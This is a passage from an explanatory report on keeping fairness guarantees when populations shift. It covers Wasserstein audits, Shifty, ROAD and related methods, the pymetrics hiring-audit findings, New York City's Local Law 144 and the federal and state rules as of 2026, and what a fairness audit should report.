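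Moving rejected people in A and accepted people in B just across the decision boundary widens the gap in favour of group A. Each move changes the acceptance rate of the person's group by $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the size of the group. The squares of the distances moved can't add up to more than $nδ^2$.

This is a knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. Here one can take part of an item by moving part of a record's weight, so the best solution is to sort records by benefit per unit of the limit they use, then move their weight in that order until the limit is reached.

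With the 2,000 people of the running example and δ = 0.01, the squared distances that people are moved can add up to at most 0.2. Suppose that, of the people whose move across the boundary would widen the gap, 40 are 0.05 from it and the rest are at least 0.1 away, with many at exactly 0.1. Moving the first 40 uses 0.0025 each, or 0.1 in total. The remaining 0.1 is enough to move 10 more at 0.01 each. Moving these 50 people widens the gap by 50/1,000, so the worst-case gap is 0.05.

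Under a weight bound, the worst-case gap of a yes/no classifier depends only on its acceptance rates, whereas in a Wasserstein ball of radius δ, it depends on how many people are near the decision boundary. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that if there is an empty margin around the boundary, the increase in the gap is at most proportional to δ² for small δ. If people are spread right up to the boundary, the increase grows at least as fast as $δ^{2/3}$. At δ = 0.01, these powers are 0.0001 and 0.046, so a margin can greatly reduce the increase. The gap is more sensitive when a group is small, because each person has a larger effect on the group's acceptance rate.

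Most of the computing effort goes into calculating distances to the decision boundary. A formula gives these distances for a linear classifier, but other models need a numerical search for the nearest boundary point. The method assumes a smooth score, so Ehyaei and colleagues applied it to logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks, but not to decision trees.

### Why prevalence shifts are outside the ball

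Ehyaei and colleagues assign an infinite cost to changing anyone's group or label, so each combination of group and label keeps its original share of the data (their Proposition 3).

A fall in group B's prevalence from 0.5 to 0.3 is therefore outside the ball at any radius. So are shifts in group proportions, for the same reason, though they don't change a fixed classifier's gap. A lender that expects prevalence to change needs a different method, such as Asiaee and Aryan's TAP-GPPS correction.

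The ball can include a change in the mix of people within a group, but its radius may have to be very large. Suppose the data record homeowners as 0 and renters as 1. If group B goes from 500 renters to 800 and prevalence stays the same among homeowners and among renters, the change totals 300, while a radius of δ = 0.01 allows only 0.2. Covering the change requires a radius of 0.39.

If everyone were within 0.5 of the boundary, the same budget could move all 500 rejected people in A and all 500 accepted people in B across it. The worst-case gap would then be 1, which would make the audit nearly useless. A small radius suits small errors in measured features or new applicants who closely resemble old ones, but not a lender that is about to serve a different mix of people.

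### What a finite sample can certify

The data are only a sample, so an auditor needs to know whether the worst-case gap calculated from them also holds for the population. The theorem by Ehyaei and colleagues requires

$$N > \max\left(\frac{16(\alpha+\beta)^2}{\rho_0^2},\; \frac{\alpha^2}{\delta^2}\right),$$

where α and β depend on the family of classifiers and the confidence level, and $\rho_0$ on how far people are from the boundary. With high probability, the worst-case gap in the sample is then at least as large as the gap in the population, for every classifier in the family.

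The theorem's formula compares the sample's worst case with the gap in the unshifted population. It shows that the radius is large enough to absorb sampling error, although the surrounding text describes this as protection against shifts in the population. A lender that also wants protection from a shift would need a larger radius.

The required sample can be very large. The proof's formula for α begins with a factor of at least 96, multiplied by a measure of how varied the classifier family is. Even if that measure were only 0.1, a radius of 0.01 would require more than 900,000 records.

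Ehyaei and colleagues also tested the method on HELOC, the home equity credit data from their resampling experiment, comparing applicants above and below the median age. In each of 10,000 runs, they drew 1,000 records, trained a support vector machine, and compared its worst-case gap at δ = 0.01 with its gap on the full dataset. The worst-case gap was typically larger.

This is useful evidence that the method works with far fewer records than the theorem requires. But the samples were drawn from the full dataset, so the test involved no shift, and the paper does not report the share of successes. An auditor could also protect against sampling error by adding a margin to the measured gap. With 500 people in each group and acceptance rates near 50%, the signed gap plus 0.05 would exceed the true value about 95% of the time. Comparing the method with this simple rule would show whether the Wasserstein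 calculation gives a tighter bound.

### Refusing to return a model

Giguere and colleagues published a method called Shifty in 2022. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), the lender gives the demographic proportions it expects in the new population, either exactly or as ranges. Shifty trains a classifier on one part of the data, with any training algorithm. It uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on the classifier's unfairness in the new population, at a chosen level of confidence. If the bound is too high, Shifty returns no model.

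This kind of guarantee is most valuable when the proportions that change belong to a different attribute from the one that defines the fairness groups. The classifier in the earlier example accepts 70% of the homeowners in group B and 30% of the renters. If the lender knows that renters will make up between 50% and 60% of B, and that nothing else will change, it can calculate that B's acceptance rate could fall to 46%, compared with 50% in group A, a gap of 0.04.

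That is within a tolerance of 0.05, but the lender also has to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 test records per group, a 95% confidence margin adds nearly 0.04. The upper bound is then almost 0.08, so the lender gets no model unless it collects more data or narrows its forecast.

In the tests by Taturyan and colleagues, Shifty achieved the smallest fairness gaps but lost much accuracy. On the survey data, its average parity gap in the 11 new states was 0.006, but its accuracy was 65.1%, 10 points below ordinary training. Its overall acceptance rate was up to 40 points from the target, which suggests it reached parity by giving nearly everyone the same decision. On COMPAS, its accuracy was close to 50%. On COMPAS and Adult, it returned no model in up to half of the ten runs at a given tolerance.

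Shifty did much better in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023), with 64.7% accuracy and a parity gap of 0.029 on COMPAS. That paper assumed Shifty had the exact distribution of the test data, whereas Taturyan and colleagues used its setting for an unknown shift. This is a plausible reason for much of the improvement, but it may not account for all of it, because the two studies also trained the underlying classifiers differently.

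The 2023 paper's method achieved smaller fairness gaps than Shifty at similar or higher accuracy. The paper attributes this to Shifty only selecting among models trained on the original data, while its own method adjusts the data to the expected shift and then trains a new model. A lender that knows its target distribution well is likely to get better results by using that knowledge in training than by using it only in a final test.

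### Limits on the size of a known kind of shift

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* derives an upper bound on a trained classifier's fairness violation, given a limit on how far the population can shift. It covers shifts in features and in prevalence, for both demographic parity and equalized odds.

The earlier identities show how this works for prevalence. Suppose prevalence in each group of the running example could rise or fall by at most 5 percentage points. Each acceptance rate changes by 0.6 times as much, so if the groups move the full 5 points in opposite directions, the parity gap reaches 0.06. The equalized odds gap stays at zero. The calculation doesn't reduce accuracy and needs no new data, but the result depends on the limit the lender chooses.

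The sample-robust method of Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, described earlier, finds the worst fairness gap that deleting a limited share of the records can produce. They also use this idea in training, so that the classifier meets the fairness constraint on many subsets as well as on the full dataset. The limit on deletions corresponds to a Jaccard index, which is the number of records two datasets share divided by the number that appear in either. Deleting 5% of the records gives an index of 0.95.

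This covers missing people without requiring the lender to guess who they are. However, Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Fairness ROAD* that the training method works only with rule-based classifiers. They also criticize most robust fairness methods, including that of Mandal and colleagues, for relying on linear models.

### Fairness within every region of the data

Grari and colleagues designed ROAD for neural networks and other models trained by gradient descent. Their motivation was that a model with a small overall gap can still have large gaps within some subgroups. On Adult and COMPAS, a model trained for demographic parity had gaps that varied widely with age. Some of the largest were in age ranges with few people, which have little influence on the overall average.

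ROAD builds on the adversarial training described earlier. It gives more weight to records where the second network can most easily predict a person's group, so the model has to improve most on those records. The weights average 1 within each group, which keeps each group's total weight fixed. A penalty on uneven weights keeps the method from putting too much weight on a few people.

Grari and colleagues report that the method combined accuracy and local fairness better than competing methods with the same overall gap on three datasets, and that it preserved fairness better under distribution shift. The method gives no numerical guarantee, because the second network tests for unfairness only approximately and the penalty only discourages distant distributions.

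Even perfect local fairness wouldn't protect against every change in the mix of people. Suppose the classifier accepts 70% of homeowners and 30% of renters in both groups, and half of each group rents. If the share of renters rises to 80% in both groups, both acceptance rates fall to 38% and parity still holds. If it rises to 80% only in group B, the gap in acceptance rates is 0.12, even though the classifier still accepts both groups at the same rate within each type of housing.

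### Matching the method to the expected change

If only group sizes will change, the lender can keep any classifier with an acceptable gap, and has reason to use STABLE only if it also needs a predictable acceptance rate. If prevalence will change, a fixed classifier that satisfies equalized odds will continue to do so, but demographic parity needs a correction or a bound on the size of the change. If the mix of people within groups will change and the lender can forecast it, the lender is better off reweighting the training data to match the forecast and testing the result on separate records than guarding against every possible reweighting.

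Methods that cover a broad range of distributions make more sense when the lender knows little about how its data differ from the population. Before using the robust classifier, the lender should compare it with one that gives every applicant the same decision, because the two may have nearly the same accuracy.

| Method | Distributions covered | Data needed | Cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
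| Min-max training, Mandal and colleagues | All reweightings in theory; weights within ε in the experiments | Labelled records with groups | 5 to 10 points of accuracy; decisions involve chance | Gaps grew more slowly with ε on most of four datasets |
| STABLE, Taturyan and colleagues | Changes in group sizes | Labelled records with groups | None in accuracy on survey data, more on Adult; twice the training time of constrained training | Acceptance rate within 1.5 points of target in 11 new states |
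| Wasserstein audit, Ehyaei and colleagues | Small changes in features, with group and label shares fixed | Labelled records, a smooth classifier and a radius | Can greatly overstate the gap at a large radius | Worst-case gap typically exceeded the full-data gap over 10,000 HELOC samples |
| Shifty, Giguere and colleagues | Demographic proportions that are known or within stated ranges | Two sets of labelled records and a forecast of the proportions | 10 points of accuracy on survey data; sometimes no model | Average parity gap of 0.006 in 11 new states |
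| Bounds under limited shift, *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* | Feature or prevalence shifts up to a stated size | A finished classifier and a limit on the shift | None in accuracy; depends on the chosen limit | Mathematical proof |
| Sample-robust training, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues | Every subset that keeps a stated share of the records | Labelled records with groups | Training works only with rule-based classifiers | Exact worst case for a given dataset and classifier |
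| ROAD, Grari and colleagues | Moderate reweightings of regions, with group sizes fixed | Labelled records with groups | No numerical guarantee | Better accuracy and local fairness at the same overall gap on three datasets |

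## Judging what a fairness audit shows

A company that buys a finished model can't choose how the developer made it fair, so it has to rely on an audit. The audit's result can depend on which decisions the auditor averages together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of this in the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers.

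The records cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 through December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model scores their results for the position, and pymetrics recommends everyone who scores above 0.5, while other applicants are unlikely to advance.

Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion in a published analysis of pooled data.

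Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact against a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. By this standard, 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.32% against Asian applicants. Those positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications and 14.74% of Asian applicants' applications, respectively. If pymetrics had recommended each group at the rate of the most recommended group in each of those positions, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

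*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, Stanford HAI's summary of the study, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but the paper gives them as shares of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 30.70%.

### Pooling as a choice of weights

Let $AR_{gj}$ be group $g$'s acceptance rate at position $j$, and let $s_{gj}$ be the share of the group's applications that go to that position. The group's pooled acceptance rate is

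$$AR_g = \sum_j s_{gj}\,AR_{gj}.$$

The shares are weights, so opposite disparities can cancel. Stanford HAI describes a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. The table illustrates this with hypothetical numbers, assuming each group sends half its applications to each job.

| Position | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
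| Finance | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Both, pooled | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

If both groups sent 80% of their applications to the warehouse job, the pooled rates would be 44% for A and 56% for B, an impact ratio of 0.79. If they sent 80% to the finance job instead, the rates would swap. The same decisions can therefore look fair, biased against A or biased against B, depending on the mix of jobs.

An employer that hires only warehouse workers gives the finance applications zero weight. A weight bound ε below 1 excludes zero weights, so even a certificate that covered every reweighting of the pooled data within ε = 0.2 would not cover this employer.

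Pooling can also produce a disparity that no single position has. Suppose one position accepts 80% of both groups and another accepts 20% of both. If A sends 80% of its applications to the first and B sends 80% to the second, the pooled rates are 68% and 32%. To separate the two effects, an auditor can write the pooled difference as

$$AR_B - AR_A = \sum_j \bar s_j\,(AR_{Bj} - AR_{Aj}) + \sum_j \overline{AR}_j\,(s_{Bj} - s_{Aj}),$$

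where the bars denote averages over the two groups. The first sum comes from unequal treatment within positions, and the second from the groups applying to different positions. In the warehouse and finance example both sums are zero, because the two disparities within positions cancel inside the first sum. The formula is therefore no substitute for looking at each position.

In Bommasani and colleagues' table of results, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.839 rather than 0.90. The ratio for White applicants is 0.962, but their pooled ratio would be 1 because their pooled acceptance rate was the highest of the four groups. The table's figures therefore appear to be averages of the ratios for individual positions, each measured against the group recommended most often for that position. The table also leaves out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. A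 simple average of such ratios gives positions with few applicants more weight than pooling all applications does.

Averages within occupational groups also hid most of the adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, just above the four-fifths threshold, but 15 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact, or 8 after correcting for testing many positions at once. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with an average below 0.8 for any racial group.

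A similar cancellation can happen inside one model. Ferrara describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that acceptance rates are equal. One test in Ferrara's thesis trains a second model to guess people's group from how much each feature contributed to their scores. If the second model guesses better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently.

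### How strong the evidence from single positions is

Testing hundreds of positions is bound to produce some false alarms. Before correction, 136 of 772 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged results to 5%. That left 82 positions, of which about four might be false alarms. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the original 136, since only 17 of 877 positions showed adverse impact against White applicants before correction.

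The positions that passed are harder to interpret. Suppose a tool's true recommendation rates for a position are 58% for White applicants and 43.5% for Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. With 200 White and 50 Black applicants, the difference would be statistically significant less than half the time. The 82 flagged positions averaged about 490 applications from Black applicants, compared with fewer than 170 for the others tested. That gap probably arises partly because disparities are easier to detect in positions with more applicants.

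Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and the analysis gives everyone else a weight of zero. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the adverse impact, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. Their expectation is reasonable for the total number of people affected, but the impact ratio for any one position could be too high or too low, depending on who chose to report their race.

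The company had tried to remove adverse impact from each model it built, and outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics funded, confirmed that it had constrained the seven models they inspected. Many positions still showed adverse impact among real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues don't compare each model's results before release with its results in use, so the cause could be a different mix of applicants, sampling error in the earlier tests or something else. Pymetrics also used 555 models across the 1,746 positions, so the results don't show how one fixed classifier performs on different populations.

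Adverse impact isn't proof of illegal discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and they couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Screening by games may also differ from screening by CV.

Any audit of group rates would miss one harm that they found. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation for any of them, a higher share than there would have been if each decision had been independent. An impact ratio is calculated from applications, so it is the same whether rejections are spread over many people or fall repeatedly on a few.

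### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations for the audit.

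For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the acceptance rate and impact ratio of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

The median can be a poor stand-in for the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose scores in two equally large groups follow normal curves whose averages are 0.2 standard deviations apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, the rates are 6.0% and 4.0%, and the ratio is 0.66.

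Audits must normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, and these can come from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on an audit that pools records in this way only if it contributed its own. A first-time user can rely on one that includes no records of its own applicants. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, adds that the employers need not have hired for the same type of position.

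Pooling data from several employers reduces sampling error, which helps a small employer that may have too few applicants for a useful estimate. But an employer that supplies 1% of the applications has only about 1% of the weight in the pooled ratio, so the ratio would hardly change however the tool treated its applicants. The worked example in the rule merges several employers' data into one table. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, and note that this may conflict with the city's guidance.

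If historical records are too few for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data from another source. DCWP has set no significance threshold and no standards for test data, but the published summary must explain where the data came from. If an auditor limits historical data to certain regions or dates, the summary should explain why. Auditors may not guess a person's missing race or sex, and must report how many people they excluded for that reason.

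The rule's treatment of small groups depends on their share of the data rather than their size. An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the records, but must still publish the group's size and acceptance rate. An auditor could therefore omit the ratio for a group of nearly 20,000 people among a million applicants, but not for a group of four among 168, the number of applicants in one of DCWP's examples.

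That example includes four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. Their 75% rate ties with that of the 16 Hispanic men for the highest. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the top rate would have been 100%, and the Hispanic men's impact ratio would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75, which is below four-fifths, even with no change in their own scores.

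Employers can't fail an audit under Local Law 144, because the law requires no particular action whatever the results. They still have to obey discrimination law, and a low impact ratio could prompt a discrimination claim.

Compliance has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DCWP agreed to most of the changes the comptroller recommended. Bommasani and colleagues also cite research on employers who decide for themselves that the law doesn't cover their tools.

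### The rules in December 2026

New York City's requirements remain in force. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* lists the rule as adopted and effective from July 5, 2023, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still lists the duties to audit, publish and notify. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, includes no planned change to the rule. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October DCWP's commissioner emphasised enforcing existing laws.

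The City Council was then considering a bill that would require third-party validation before anyone could sell or deploy an AI system. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that this would burden low-risk tools as well as risky ones. Its testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), proposed limiting the requirement to high-risk uses and replacing approval with risk assessment and documentation.

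The EEOC's guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, should stay in place until January 2027, when their planned withdrawal would take effect. According to National Law Review, the withdrawal would not change how other federal agencies apply the guidelines.

The guidelines were never binding as a statute is, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act lets the EEOC issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The Act's own disparate impact provisions still protect workers, as former EEOC chair Burrows argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). But an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and the Supreme Court is due to hear one that, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*, may affect employment law.

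Another federal proposal could disrupt New York City's audits. The city's rule takes its racial and sex categories from the EEO-1 form, on which large employers report the make-up of their workforce. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed abolishing that form, as Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein (2026) explain in *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*. If the EEOC abolishes it, the city may have to define the categories itself.

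States are moving the other way. New York State has written disparate impact claims into its human rights law, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. California regulators have made clear that existing discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring decisions. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July that the state's legislators were also considering new testing and transparency requirements.

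The EU's AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk by default. Bommasani and colleagues, writing before August 2, 2026, give that as the date when duties for providers and users of these tools begin. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those duties, so a company should check the current timetable.

### What fragility implies for a pass mark

One could conclude from the evidence on reweighting that passing a fairness audit on one sample is weak evidence of fairness in deployment. The skin-condition and intensive care models support this view, because their fairness results did not hold for new patients. The hiring data passed when all positions were pooled, even though 82 positions had adverse impact.

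A pass still has some value. A fixed classifier that satisfies equalized odds will continue to satisfy it when only prevalence changes, and a change in group sizes alone breaks none of the usual criteria. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, penalizing the parity gap during training still helped in new years and states. The value of a pass depends on the measure and on what changes, and a buyer who can describe the change can often calculate its effect.

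The opposite response is that almost any useful classifier would fail a worst-case test, so such tests can't be used to decide whether a classifier passes an audit. This is easy to check with the formula for worst-case weights. The table gives the weight bound at which the worst reweighting, with group sizes fixed, lowers the impact ratio to 0.8.

| Classifier | Acceptance rates | Impact ratio | Breaking point (ε) |
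|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parity, half accepted | 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| DCWP's first example, women and men | 47.0% and 48.0% | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| pymetrics pooled, Black and White applicants | 52.5% and 58.3% | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Exact parity, three quarters accepted | 75% and 75% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Exact parity, nine tenths accepted | 90% and 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A requirement to pass at ε = 0.2 would reject the first three classifiers, including one with no gap at all. It would reject every classifier that accepts half its applicants or fewer, so no tool for a competitive job could pass. The last classifier passes easily because it accepts almost everyone. The result depends only on acceptance rates, so a regulator that used it as a pass mark would reward high acceptance rates rather than small gaps between groups.

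That objection applies to tests that allow every reweighting within a bound, but it is much weaker when the weights have to describe real populations. Testing each position separately is a worst-case test. When both groups apply to positions in the same proportions, the pooled gap is an average of the gaps at individual positions, so no mix of positions can have a larger gap than the worst one. In the pymetrics data, about 11% of positions failed this test for Black applicants. Some of the others would probably fail with more data, but the test clearly doesn't reject everything.

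A sensible audit would pass a tool only if the fairness gap stays within tolerance, after allowing for sampling error, in each population where the buyer will use the tool and under each change the buyer expects. The breaking point under arbitrary weights is still worth publishing, because a buyer who learns that a result fails at ε = 0.07 knows that a modest bias in who entered the data could have produced the pass, and can look for one.

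### What an audit should report

Impact ratios need intervals as much as differences do. If $p_g$ and $n_g$ are a group's acceptance rate and size, and $p_*$ and $n_*$ are those of the most accepted group, an approximate 95% interval for the impact ratio $r$ runs from $r/k$ to $r \times k$, where

$$k = \exp\!\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-p_g}{n_g\,p_g} + \frac{1-p_*}{n_*\,p_*}}\right).$$

In DCWP's first example, the tool selected 555 of 1,181 women and 667 of 1,390 men, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.98, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.06. The tool also selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. The ratio of their selection rate to that of White men, the group with the highest rate, is 0.79, with an interval from 0.44 to 1.40. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The interval is only a rough guide for so small a group, and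 it does not account for the role of chance in which group has the highest rate.

For someone else to be able to use a result, the audit should report:

1. The population and dates. State which employers, positions and places the records come from, when the decisions were made, which version of the model made them and what cutoff it used. Say how many people the auditor left out, and why.

2. The weights and any pooling. Give each employer's and position's share of each group's applications. Publish results for each position next to the pooled figure, or for groups of similar positions where the numbers are too small. New York City's rule doesn't require this breakdown.

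3. Group sizes and intervals. The city requires the sizes but not the intervals. For error rates, give the numbers of positives and negatives too, and mark any inconclusive result as such.

4. Gaps by subgroup. Besides combinations of race and sex, include categories whose proportions are likely to change, such as region, age or type of job. A buyer can then multiply each subgroup's acceptance rate by its share of the buyer's own applicants, and estimate the gap it should expect.

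5. The worst-case gap at a stated ε. Explain why that bound is plausible, and say whether group sizes and prevalences stay fixed, because the answer can differ greatly. Give the breaking point too. For a tool with known labels, report the worst case for equalized odds separately.

6. Conditions for repeating the audit. A yearly audit can miss a change that happens a month after it. The auditor should also name the events that end the result's validity, such as retraining, a new cutoff or use for a new kind of job. Numerical limits help here. In the running example, demographic parity drifts out of tolerance once one group's prevalence moves by about 8 percentage points, so the audit could tell the lender to repeat the test before then.

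The auditor should choose the records independently wherever possible, and say so if the audited company had any influence over them.
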